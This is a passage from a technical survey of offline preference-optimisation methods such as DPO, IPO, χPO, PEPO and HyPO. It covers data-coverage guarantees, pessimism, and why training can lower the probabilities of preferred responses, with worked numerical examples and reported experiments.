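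With √ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the third response gets 10% of the probability. At β = 0.1 it gets 63%.

Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO can output such a policy. The policy does minimise the DPO loss exactly, because it has the same margin between the covered responses as the KL-regularised optimum. But the optimum also minimises the loss, and the construction does not show which of the two training would reach. Huang and colleagues' definition of DPO excludes the policy because it does not allow any probability on a response that π_ref never produces.

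A language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty cannot be infinite in practice, but a smaller one can still occur. Suppose the three rewards are equal, β = 1, and π_ref gives the third response a probability of one in a million. A dataset of 100,000 pairs drawn from π_ref would probably not contain that response. If a policy produces the third response 10% of the time, J is about 1.0 below its maximum, while the mean squared error in the implied reward is still about 0.01.

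Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall in J is of order C·√ε if π_ref covers every policy, where C bounds the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Two-stage RLHF needs less. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the policy from the second stage satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

As in the earlier comparison with π_ref, the policy's KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in learned reward, which is at most 2R′. So π_ref only needs to cover policies whose KL penalty is at most 2R′.

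This separation depends on bounding the reward model but not DPO's implied reward. Song and colleagues also justify this difference by noting that developers can clip reward scores. They show that DPO would have the same guarantee if a developer could first remove every policy too far from π_ref. The weaker condition can still be demanding, because a policy at a KL divergence of 1 from π_ref might produce some response 10% of the time although π_ref produces it about 22,000 times less often. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to give two-stage RLHF a single-policy guarantee.

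### What no method can learn

Coverage of individual tokens is not enough, because judges compare whole responses. Consider responses of two tokens, each A or B, and a dataset that only ever compares AB with BA. At both positions, A and B appear equally often. Judges split evenly, and two explanations fit:

- Each A is worth 1 and each B is worth 0, so AA is the best response with a reward of 2, and BB is the worst with 0.
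- Each B is worth 1 and each A is worth 0, so BB is the best and AA the worst.

Under both explanations, AB and BA have a reward of 1, so the data would be the same under either, however many pairs there are. Any policy's expected rewards under the two explanations add up to 2, so if both are equally plausible, the policy falls short of the best response by 1 on average.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that takes a sequence of actions, such as writing a response token by token. They prove that even if the benchmark's actions at each step are at most C times as frequent as in the data, there are problems on which no method's error shrinks with more data. The ratio for a whole sequence can also be exponentially larger than the ratio for a single step. If each of 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under the benchmark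 as in the data, the whole response is about 14,000 times as likely.

Their second lower bound concerns whole sequences. If the benchmark gives no sequence more than C times its probability in the data, then for some problems every method falls short of the benchmark by at least order √((C − 1)/n), or C − 1 if that is smaller. With C = 101, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 thus takes at least on the order of 10,000 comparisons. Guarantees based on single-policy concentrability are therefore close to the best available.

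Learning is harder if preferences do not follow BTL. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough to find an approximate minimax winner. Establishing that no policy beats the winner also requires evidence about how the winner's responses compare with others.

### Pessimism

A single-policy guarantee usually comes from pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of responses with little data. Suppose a rare response won six of eight comparisons with a common one, giving it an estimated advantage of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.82. Another response won 120 of 200 comparisons with the same opponent, giving it an estimated advantage of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.14. The rare response has the higher estimate, but subtracting two standard errors from each gives −0.53 for the rare response and 0.12 for the other, which reverses the choice.

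Zhu, Jordan and Jiao apply this idea to rewards that are linear in known features φ(y). According to Zhan and colleagues, Zhu et al. build an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, shaped by the feature covariance Σ of the data, and treat every weight vector inside it as possible. A response's lowest reward over the ellipsoid is its estimated reward minus a multiple of √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is the uncertainty measure suggested in the previous section for checking coverage.

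Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to general reward models in three steps.

1. Fit a reward model by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function whose likelihood is almost as high as the fitted model's.
3. For each policy, find the reward function in this set that makes its advantage over a reference distribution smallest. Choose the policy whose smallest advantage is largest.

The third step uses an advantage because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the opening example, the set includes reward functions that give the third response the lowest permitted score, so the pessimistic method avoids that response even if it is the best one.

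The error shrinks as 1/√n, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the benchmark. If the reference distribution is the data's own, this coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio of the benchmark's probability to the data's. In that case, the learned policy is also at least as good as the data's source. The error is also divided by the smallest slope of the link between rewards and preferences, and for BTL this again makes it grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The third step is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty term in practice.

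### Pessimism inside a direct loss

A direct method has no separate reward model whose estimates can be lowered, but a term that involves π_ref can have a similar effect. The table shows three such terms applied to the policies from the opening example.

| Quantity | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.03, 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss at β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| KL divergence from π_ref | 0.05 | 1.81 |
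| C(π), relative to π_ref | 1.10 | 8.29 |
| Cross-entropy on samples from π_ref | 1.00 | 2.85 |

All three terms favour the first policy. They differ in what they cost to compute and in how strongly they penalise rare responses.

Huang and colleagues choose C(π), which is the χ² divergence from π_ref up to scale and an added constant, because it measures how wrong a reward model fitted to samples from π_ref can be about π. For a learned reward r̂ with mean squared error ε under π_ref, the argument is briefly as follows.

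1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated value of any policy π is wrong by at most √(C(π)·ε).
2. For any β > 0, √(C(π)·ε) is at most β·C(π) + ε/(4β).
3. Let π̂ maximise the estimated value minus β·C(π). By steps 1 and 2, its true value is at least this maximum minus ε/(4β), and the maximum is at least what the benchmark π* scores.
4. Applying step 1 to π* shows that π̂ falls short of π* by at most √(C(π*)·ε) + β·C(π*) + ε/(4β).

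The learned policy's coefficient has dropped out, leaving only the benchmark's. Step 2 does not work with a KL penalty because the penalty grows too slowly. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that π_ref produces with probability one in a million, the KL divergence is about 6 but C(π) is about 250,000.

Huang and colleagues derive a direct loss by repeating DPO's change of variables with the new penalty. The change of variables fails for the χ² penalty alone because the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, but it works once a KL penalty of any positive strength is added. The resulting method, χPO, replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clips the difference between the two responses' values of z + log z.

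χPO's target policy cannot move as far from the reference policy as DPO's can. If rewards lie between 0 and R, DPO's target can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^(R/β), while χPO's can raise it by a factor of order 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

χPO's guarantee has the three terms of step 4, with ε of order V²·e^(4R)·log|Π|/n. Here V bounds the implied reward differences of every policy in the class, and |Π| is the number of policies. If β suits the benchmark, the error is of order √(C(π*)/n). The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown. A value of β that ignores it gives an error of order C(π*)/√n, so at C(π*) = 10 the same guarantee needs ten times as much data.

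χPO's guarantee assumes that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, that the policy class contains the target policy, and that V is finite for every response, including those absent from the data. The last assumption limits how much probability a policy can give to rare responses. At V/β = 20, a policy in χPO's class can give a response at most about 21 times its probability under π_ref, while the same bound on V in DPO's class allows a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. But the clipping in χPO's loss affects only the recorded pairs, so in practice it does not enforce the bound on responses that never appear in the data.

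Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add the cross-entropy fine-tuning loss in the last row of the table to the DPO loss. The combination is simple, and developers already use cross-entropy terms, as in CPO. The method's single-policy guarantee requires a convexity condition on the policy class that language models do not satisfy, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it. The method also needs samples from a base policy that the data cover well, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses in the dataset.

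Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, take a more heuristic approach that needs no knowledge of D_y. They use an ensemble of models to estimate the uncertainty u of each response's reward. Subtracting u from the reward adds u(preferred) − u(dispreferred) to the quantity inside DPO's logistic function, so an uncertain preferred response gets a smaller push. The two terms cancel when both responses are equally uncertain, so the paper's main method instead multiplies each implied reward by a factor that depends on its own uncertainty. This method outperformed DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's dialogue data. However, the correction applies only to recorded responses, so it does not directly address the third response in the opening example.

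### An ensemble that does not need the source of the data

Some of the models that generated the responses in UltraFeedback are proprietary, so nobody training a small model on it can compute D_y. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes a four-step method, PEPO, for this case.

1. Split the dataset into L separate parts.
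2. Train a DPO-like policy on each part, with a small shift that makes each win rate count for slightly less. The theoretical shift has the effect of adding two losses to a response's record, so that six wins out of eight count as six out of ten.
3. Rescale each policy so that its average log-ratio to π_ref on the responses in the other parts is zero.
4. Give each response the smallest of its rescaled probabilities, and normalise.

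The opening example shows why taking the smallest value across the ensemble helps. Suppose the two tied policies form an ensemble with L = 2, and the first two responses appear equally often in the data. Rescaling gives (0.64, 0.32, 0.11) and (0.64, 0.32, 9.65). The policies agree on the responses in the data, and the minimum discards the second policy's high value for the third. Normalising these minimums gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The minimum would not remove the error if both policies overrated the third response.

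The theorem covers finite tables of prompts and responses and requires no knowledge of D_y or C(π*). Up to logarithms, PEPO's shortfall in J is at most the smaller of

√(C(π*)·e^R·X·A²/n) and C_∞·e^R·X·A²/(β·n),

where X is the number of prompts, A the number of responses, R the largest reward and C_∞ the largest ratio π*(y)/D_y(y). In the same tables, χPO's bound grows with A rather than A², but it needs D_y, and it needs C(π*) for the best rate. For texts, A is the number of possible responses, so the bound is far too large to be informative.

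The proof has a gap at the step that establishes pessimism. It assumes that each policy in the ensemble reproduces the shifted win rate of every pair in its part of the data. With three responses, a policy has two free margins but must match three win rates. It can do so only if the win rates satisfy the triangle condition, which those from a finite sample rarely do, even if the judges follow BTL exactly. The theorem therefore needs a further argument for prompts with more than two responses.

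The ensemble is also larger in theory than in practice. The theorem sets the ensemble size L to 3.5·log(X·A²/δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For one prompt with 20 responses and δ = 0.05, this gives L = 32. In an experiment with 20 responses, L = 3 worked best.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of knowing D_y. Its three responses have average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1 and appear in the data with probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, so C is 1.08 for the best response and 33 for the least common one. When π_ref equalled D_y, both χPO and PEPO did better than DPO. In a second version, π_ref gave almost all its probability to the third response and 0.00025 to the best one. The best response then has C = 4,000 relative to π_ref, so χPO treated its high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response. PEPO still found the best response once the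 dataset was large enough. DPO failed in this version because the data could not rule out the two rare responses.

The language-model experiments trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. A language model judged each trained model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against those of its starting model. The table gives each method's percentage win rate at its best epoch.

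| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

Standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is clear, but it is weaker evidence for the theory. The experiments used two to four ensemble members and a constant shift, and took the minimum for each token rather than each response. Combining several models may also improve answers for reasons unrelated to pessimism.

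Sampling by whole responses is slow because the method must generate each response and reject it if the members disagree. Evaluation on one GPU took about 80 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for the token version. Training is faster than DPO's if the members train in parallel, since each trains on only part of the data. PEPO produces a rule for combining models rather than a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

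### Learning from similar responses

Finite tables treat each response as unrelated to the others, but if responses share features, we can learn a good deal about a response that never appears in the data. Suppose the features of a two-token response record whether each token is A, so AA is (1, 1), AB is (1, 0), BA is (0, 1) and BB is (0, 0). Comparisons of AB with BA reveal only the difference between the two feature weights. Adding comparisons of AB with BB reveals the first weight and therefore the second. This determines the reward of AA relative to the other responses, although no comparison includes AA.

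For linear rewards, Chen and Tan prove in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that if the feature difference between some two responses is not a linear combination of the differences in the data, there are problems on which no method's error goes to zero. If every such difference is a linear combination, their algorithm's error does go to zero. It estimates the reward difference between two responses as a weighted sum of the log-odds of the recorded pairs, with weights that minimise the variance.

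They also replace the usual 1/√n rate with one that depends on the problem. For large n, the expected shortfall in reward is at most

exp(−n/(c·H)),

where c is a constant and H measures the problem's hardness. The rate is exponential because the method only has to pick the best response. It picks a worse one only if sampling noise exceeds the gap in reward, and the probability of that falls exponentially. A worst-case bound of order 1/√n still holds when the gaps are tiny.

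H is the largest value of γ/Δ² over all responses other than the best, where Δ is the gap in reward between a response and the best one, and γ is proportional to the variance of the estimate of that gap. In the two-token example, suppose each A adds 1 to the reward. If half the comparisons pair AB with BA and half pair AB with BB, H is 4. If only 1% pair AB with BB and the rest pair AB with BA, H is 101, and the same guarantee needs about 25 times as many records. Chen and Tan prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this dependence on H in general.

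H depends on every response that is worse than the best, because the method must rule out each of them. The problem is therefore hard if the data give little information about even one bad response. This requirement is closer to all-policy coverage than to single-policy coverage. A pessimistic method, by contrast, can ignore such a response. Chen and Tan also choose one response per prompt without a KL penalty, so their rate does not apply to DPO.

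The variance term γ can help in choosing which comparisons to label. It depends on the features and on how often each pair appears, not on the labels, so a developer with suitable features could calculate it before paying for any labels. In the example, γ implies that half the budget should go to comparisons of AB with BB. For a language model, the features are a modelling choice, and no way of spending the budget will reveal a difference that they miss.

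Policies can extrapolate in the same way. In an example by Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the policy's scores are linear in these features, and π_ref is uniform. Suppose the data compare only the second and third responses, and the best DPO margin between them is log 2 in favour of the second. The features then force the same margin between the first and second, so the policy becomes (0.57, 0.29, 0.14). It gives the highest probability to the first response, which no judge has seen. This improves the policy if the reward follows the same features, but is a mistake if it does not.

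### Adding new samples

A developer who can sample from the model during training has a cheaper remedy than collecting new labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, minimises the DPO loss on the fixed dataset plus λ times the KL divergence from π_ref, which it estimates from the current policy's responses without labelling them. In the opening example, the policy that produces the third response 91% of the time would soon generate it, and the penalty of 1.81 would count against that policy.

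Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts with two models, using GPT-4 to compute win rates.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversations out of 10, the starting model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, they scored 26.0, 28.4 and 30.7 respectively. So the KL term mainly prevented a loss on MT-Bench and added to DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. HyPO still had lower win rates on summaries than full two-stage training. It is no longer purely offline, but it needs neither a reward model nor new judgements.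 Its unlabelled samples can only hold the policy near π_ref, and cannot show that an unseen response is good.

Learning that an unseen response is good requires new feedback. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, study how an existing preference dataset can reduce the amount needed. They assume K responses with rewards that are linear in features. Their algorithm starts with a probability distribution over the reward weights and updates it with the offline preferences. In each later round, it draws one set of weights from the distribution, gives the response that is best under those weights, and updates the distribution with the reward it receives. It therefore sometimes tries uncertain responses, which is the opposite of pessimism and makes sense only when feedback continues.

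Agnihotri and colleagues also calculate how much offline data would be enough to identify the best response without online feedback. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/(p²·ε), where p is the probability of the rarest response in the data and ε is the permitted probability of error. For ten equally common responses, ε = 0.05, a smallest reward gap of 1 on the log-odds scale and no prior reason to favour any response, their formula gives about 17,000 comparisons. If the rarest response makes up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the number rises to about 1.7 million. Their online phase avoids this requirement by testing the doubtful responses directly. However, it uses numerical rewards, which in practice usually come from a reward model that may be wrong about the same rare responses.

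## Why can training lower the loss and make the policy worse?

The guarantees so far apply to a policy whose population loss is near its minimum. Training instead lowers the empirical loss step by step until the developer stops it. Responses can get worse while this loss falls, partly because most pairs have a single label and partly because the same network parameters determine the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

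### One label per pair

Suppose every pair has one label and some policy's margins have the right sign on every record. Doubling the policy's scores log[π(y|x)/µ(y|x)] and renormalising doubles every margin, which lowers the logistic loss on every record. Repeating this brings the loss as close to zero as we like without reaching it, so no policy minimises the loss. In UltraFeedback, the labels for one prompt cannot form a cycle, so a flexible enough network could give every margin the right sign.

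A single label for y is the same whether three in four judges or all of them prefer y, so the record contains no information that would make training stop at a finite margin.

Under the logistic loss, the margin keeps growing whatever the value of β, which changes only the speed. With β = 1, plain gradient descent on a free margin reaches 2.2 after 10 units of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate), 6.9 after 1,000 units and 11.5 after 100,000. Under the squared loss with m = 1, the margin is within a millionth of 1 after 10 units and stays there. Language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam or Adafactor, which divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the shrinking gradient of the logistic loss slows them less than it slows plain gradient descent.

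### Examples with two to four responses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show the difference on problems without prompts. In the first, judges always prefer y₁ to y₂, and both π_ref and the comparison distribution are uniform. As explained earlier, DPO's solution gives y₁ probability 1 whatever the strength τ of the KL penalty. The Borda scores are 3/4 and 1/4, so IPO's solution gives y₁ probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. With IPO, the penalty therefore still controls how far the policy moves from π_ref.

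The second problem has three responses and one label per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Training ran for 18,000 steps with Adam on a policy with one free parameter per response, and was repeated with ten random seeds. The DPO policy ended up always producing a, whatever the value of τ. The IPO policy stayed near π_ref when τ was large. With a uniform π_ref, the least-squares formula gives IPO's probabilities for a, b and c as (0.34, 0.33, 0.32) at τ = 10, (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at τ = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at τ = 0.1.

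A third problem is meant to show that DPO removes any response that has never won. However, the printed dataset contains only a win of a over b and a win of b over a. Response c does not appear, so neither loss can change its probability relative to the others. If we add a record in which c loses to b, DPO drives c's probability towards zero at every τ, while IPO leaves it at 0.23 when τ = 1. Responses that have never won are common in real data, because most responses appear in only a few comparisons.

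All these cases follow one rule. When each response has its own parameter, the logistic loss has a finite minimiser only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group has at least one recorded win over the other. The second problem violates this rule because no response beats a, as does the extended third problem, where c beats no response. A cycle of three labels satisfies the rule, and DPO's minimiser is then π_ref.

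The last problem has four responses with known preference probabilities. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and the fourth 75% of the time, and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 DPO chose the first response and IPO the fourth. Uniform comparisons cannot explain this result, because under them each response's predicted win rate at the minimum of the logistic loss equals its Borda score, so DPO ranks responses in Borda order, as IPO does. The fourth response has a Borda score of 0.69 and the first 0.50. DPO would prefer the first only if the second were its opponent in more than about half of the comparisons.

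### The summarisation experiment

In the summarisation experiment mentioned earlier, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the two losses. They used a T5 language model and the TL;DR dataset, in which human judges compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred summaries to get π_ref. They then trained it for 20,000 steps of 32 records with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βv)) and the squared loss (βv − 1)², each with µ = π_ref and with µ = 1. Every run included a small penalty, with coefficient 0.005, on KL divergence from π_ref. Of the values they tried for β (0.1, 0.5 and 1), the logistic loss did best at 0.1, and the squared loss did about equally well at all three.

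Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries at regular intervals, with instructions that described a rater "who prefers very short and high quality summaries". Quality improved at a similar rate under both losses and peaked at about step 2,000, then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed fairly stable with the squared loss. In a direct comparison of the two logistic runs, the judge slightly preferred µ = 1 early on and strongly preferred µ = π_ref after about step 5,000, but by then both were much worse than at their peak.

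At the end of training, the average margin was about 73 under the logistic loss with either base. At β = 0.1, that margin minimises the expected loss only if 99.93% of judges agree with the recorded label. If a quarter of judges disagree with it, the expected loss at this margin is 1.83, compared with 0.69 before training. The training loss does not reflect this increase because it uses only the recorded label, for which the loss is 0.0007.

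Under the squared loss, the reported margins are 4.7 with µ = π_ref and 4.9 with µ = 1. These cannot come from a successful run at β = 0.5, the value used in the plots, because the target margin there is 2. At that β, an average margin of 4.7 implies an average loss of at least 1.79, which is above the starting loss of 1. The reported margins would fit a run at β = 0.1, where the target is 10.

The reported curvatures, 0.0007 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss, omit the factor β² discussed earlier. Including it gives 0.0000066 for the logistic loss at β = 0.1, and 0.02 at β = 0.1 or 0.5 at β = 0.5 for the squared loss. The squared loss's curvature is then about 3,000 times the logistic loss's if both use β = 0.1, and about 75,000 times if the squared loss uses β = 0.5. These ratios depend on how each loss is scaled.

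The experiment agrees with the theory but cannot establish that curvature caused the collapse. It used one small model, one task and one automatic judge with a stated preference for brevity. The peak came just as the learning rate finished its linear rise over the first 2,000 steps, so a different schedule might have moved it. Agarwal and colleagues suspect another cause, the falling probabilities of the recorded responses. Under the logistic loss, the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred summaries dropped sharply, the dispreferred ones faster, whereas both fell only mildly under the squared loss.

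### Falling probabilities at the optimum

It seems odd that training on a preferred response can make it less likely, but some of this decline would occur even if training reached the ideal policy. Suppose both responses in each pair come from π_ref. Averaged over all responses, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from π_ref. The change for preferred responses minus the change for dispreferred ones is the average margin in the labelled direction. Combining the two facts gives

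average change in log π(preferred) = ½ · (average margin) − KL(π_ref‖π).

In the earlier example with three responses, the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 has an average margin of 0.50 and KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.33. The log-probability of preferred responses therefore falls by 0.08 on average, even though this policy maximises J. For example, the middle response is preferred to the worst one 73% of the time, but its probability drops from 0.30 to 0.29 because the best response gains so much.

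A less welcome effect at the minimiser, described in the previous section, is that probability moves to responses that the data do not cover. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that neither the DPO nor the IPO loss changes if we multiply the probabilities of both responses by the same factor. This problem would remain with a perfect optimiser.

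### Falling probabilities from shared parameters

During training, a further decline can come from the parameters that the two responses share. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of log π(preferred) and log π(dispreferred) with respect to the parameters. A small step that widens the margin moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋, so it changes log π(preferred) in proportion to

‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋.

The preferred response becomes less likely when g₊·g₋ exceeds ‖g₊‖². This requires g₋ to be longer than g₊ and to point in a similar direction. The loss function affects only the size of the step, so every loss that widens the margin has this problem.

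If responses are one token long and the hidden state is fixed, training on a single pair cannot lower the probability of the preferred response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that log π(preferred) then changes in proportion to 1 − π(preferred) + π(dispreferred), which is never negative. But training also changes the hidden state, which affects the probability of every token. The invented example below isolates that effect.

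Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 90% of the time and with "Never" and "Yes" 5% each, and a developer trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". Suppose the output vectors of "Never" and "No" differ only in one direction, in which the components of "Never", "No" and "Yes" are −2, −1 and 1. Making "No" more likely relative to "Never" then means moving the hidden state in the positive direction, which raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers the logits of the other two answers.

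| Margin | DPO loss at β = 1 | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

Razin and colleagues prove the general version for gradient descent with very small steps, treating each hidden state as a free parameter. The tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors align with the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

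In experiments on real models, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer. Each model was trained for 100 steps on a single prompt, which asked whether it would make a given statement, and a pair of one-token answers. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while tokens such as "Maybe" and "No" became more likely. These figures are the largest drops between any two training steps, averaged over runs, so the drop over the full 100 steps may be smaller. With IPO, the drop was as large for "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B but usually smaller for other models and answer pairs. The IPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain part of the difference.

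For longer responses, Razin and colleagues replace the gradients in the condition above with sums of hidden states. Their similarity score, CHES, is H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The score simplifies their theorem by setting many coefficients to 1, although only about 69% of them were positive in the models they checked. Hidden states usually have positive inner products with one another, so the score tends to be high when the dispreferred response is longer.

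When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the log-probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance between the responses did not predict the decline in this test, although Pal and colleagues, who introduced DPOP, had suggested that a small edit distance was the cause.

### Probabilities and log-probabilities

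Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different explanation, based on the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The gradient for the dispreferred response is π(preferred)/π(dispreferred) times as large as the gradient for the preferred response. As the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit if β is below 1, while the gradient for the preferred response vanishes. They argue that DPO then merely suppresses dispreferred responses, and that reward models avoid this problem because the gradients for the two scores are always equal and opposite.

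The contrast comes from the choice of variable. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's two gradients are also equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. This comparison is more relevant because a network computes log-probabilities from its logits. Yan and colleagues report in their own appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale for both responses. DPO does differ from a reward model in that its probabilities must sum to one. Lowering both reward scores by the same amount changes nothing, but when both responses become less probable, others must become more probable.

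Part of their observation still holds after this correction. If each response has its own free logit, one gradient step raises log π(preferred) in proportion to 1 − π(preferred) + π(dispreferred) and lowers log π(dispreferred) in proportion to 1 − π(dispreferred) + π(preferred). With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the changes are in the ratio +0.5 to −1.5, so the dispreferred response's log-probability falls three times as fast as the preferred response's rises.

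They also trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, while that of the two unseen responses rose. The effects were much smaller when they trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one epoch on mathematics problems. When both responses came from the same model family as the model being trained, the average log-probability per token of preferred responses fell from −0.918 to −0.968 in the smaller model and from −0.360 to −0.363 in the larger one. For a 200-token response, the total log-probability would fall by about 10 in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger one.

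Lower response probabilities did not coincide with worse answers in these runs. In the smaller model, the share of answers with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1%, although both preferred and dispreferred responses became less likely. When an external model wrote the dispreferred responses, preferred responses became more likely, but the share of answers with full marks fell to 28.3% or less.

### When the lost probability goes to harmful responses

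A decline in the preferred response's probability matters most when the responses that gain probability are worse. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses to about 370 prompts. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs compared two similar texts. DPO lowered the loss, but it also lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

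The table shows the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses under several versions of this training.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| IPO | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| IPO with a likelihood term | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on refusals paired with compliant responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |

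The fifth row uses a CHES score adjusted for length. Preferred responses still became less likely, but refusal rates rose more than they did with the likelihood term. When the pairs contrast refusal with compliance, probability lost by one refusal can go to other refusals. The average log-probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own.

### What the remedies change

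A bounded loss gives each margin a finite target, which solves the problem of single labels. It does not change the direction of the gradient on a pair, so it cannot prevent the decline caused by shared parameters. In the invented example, IPO with m = 1 stops at the second row, where "Yes" has already risen from 5% to 29%. The target can also be too large to help. Razin and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for IPO, which gives a target margin of 50 under the usual formula. This may be why IPO lowered the probabilities even more than DPO did.

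A likelihood term adds −λ·log π(preferred) to the DPO loss. Its gradient with respect to log π(preferred) has constant size λ, while DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The term also means that lowering the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by the same factor now raises the loss, whereas it leaves the DPO loss unchanged. However, as λ grows, the minimiser moves from the KL-regularised optimum towards the distribution the preferred responses came from, whether or not those responses are good.

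Jiang and colleagues instead apply the likelihood term to the data that trained π_ref, which keeps the policy near π_ref rather than near the preferred responses. They also replace the logistic loss with −σ(v), using a constant base. On a pair with η above 1/2, this loss keeps falling as v grows, even when judges disagree, so only the likelihood term can stop the margins from growing.

Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, gives the two responses different values of β. With 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the other, the quantity inside the logistic function is 0.08·v + 0.02·log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)]. The second term penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. On mathematics, Flex-DPO improved on DPO by at most one percentage point. On writing poems, quality peaked when β for the other response was near 0.08 and declined at lower values.

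Fisch and colleagues proposed reward distillation, which trains the policy to match the score differences of a reward model instead of the labels. Each pair's target is then finite as long as the scores are. The reward model can also score unlabelled pairs, which extends the constraints beyond the recorded comparisons. But the policy inherits the reward model's errors, and the method needs the second model that direct alignment was meant to avoid.

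Early stopping limits how far the parameters can move without changing the loss function. It suits the problem of single labels, where margins grow gradually, but the stopping point has to be chosen using held-out judgements of quality because the training loss keeps falling. It is less reliable against displacement, which can be worst at the start. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained a preference for "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a harmless variant, "no" with a space in front, so stopping at step five would have kept the worse policy.

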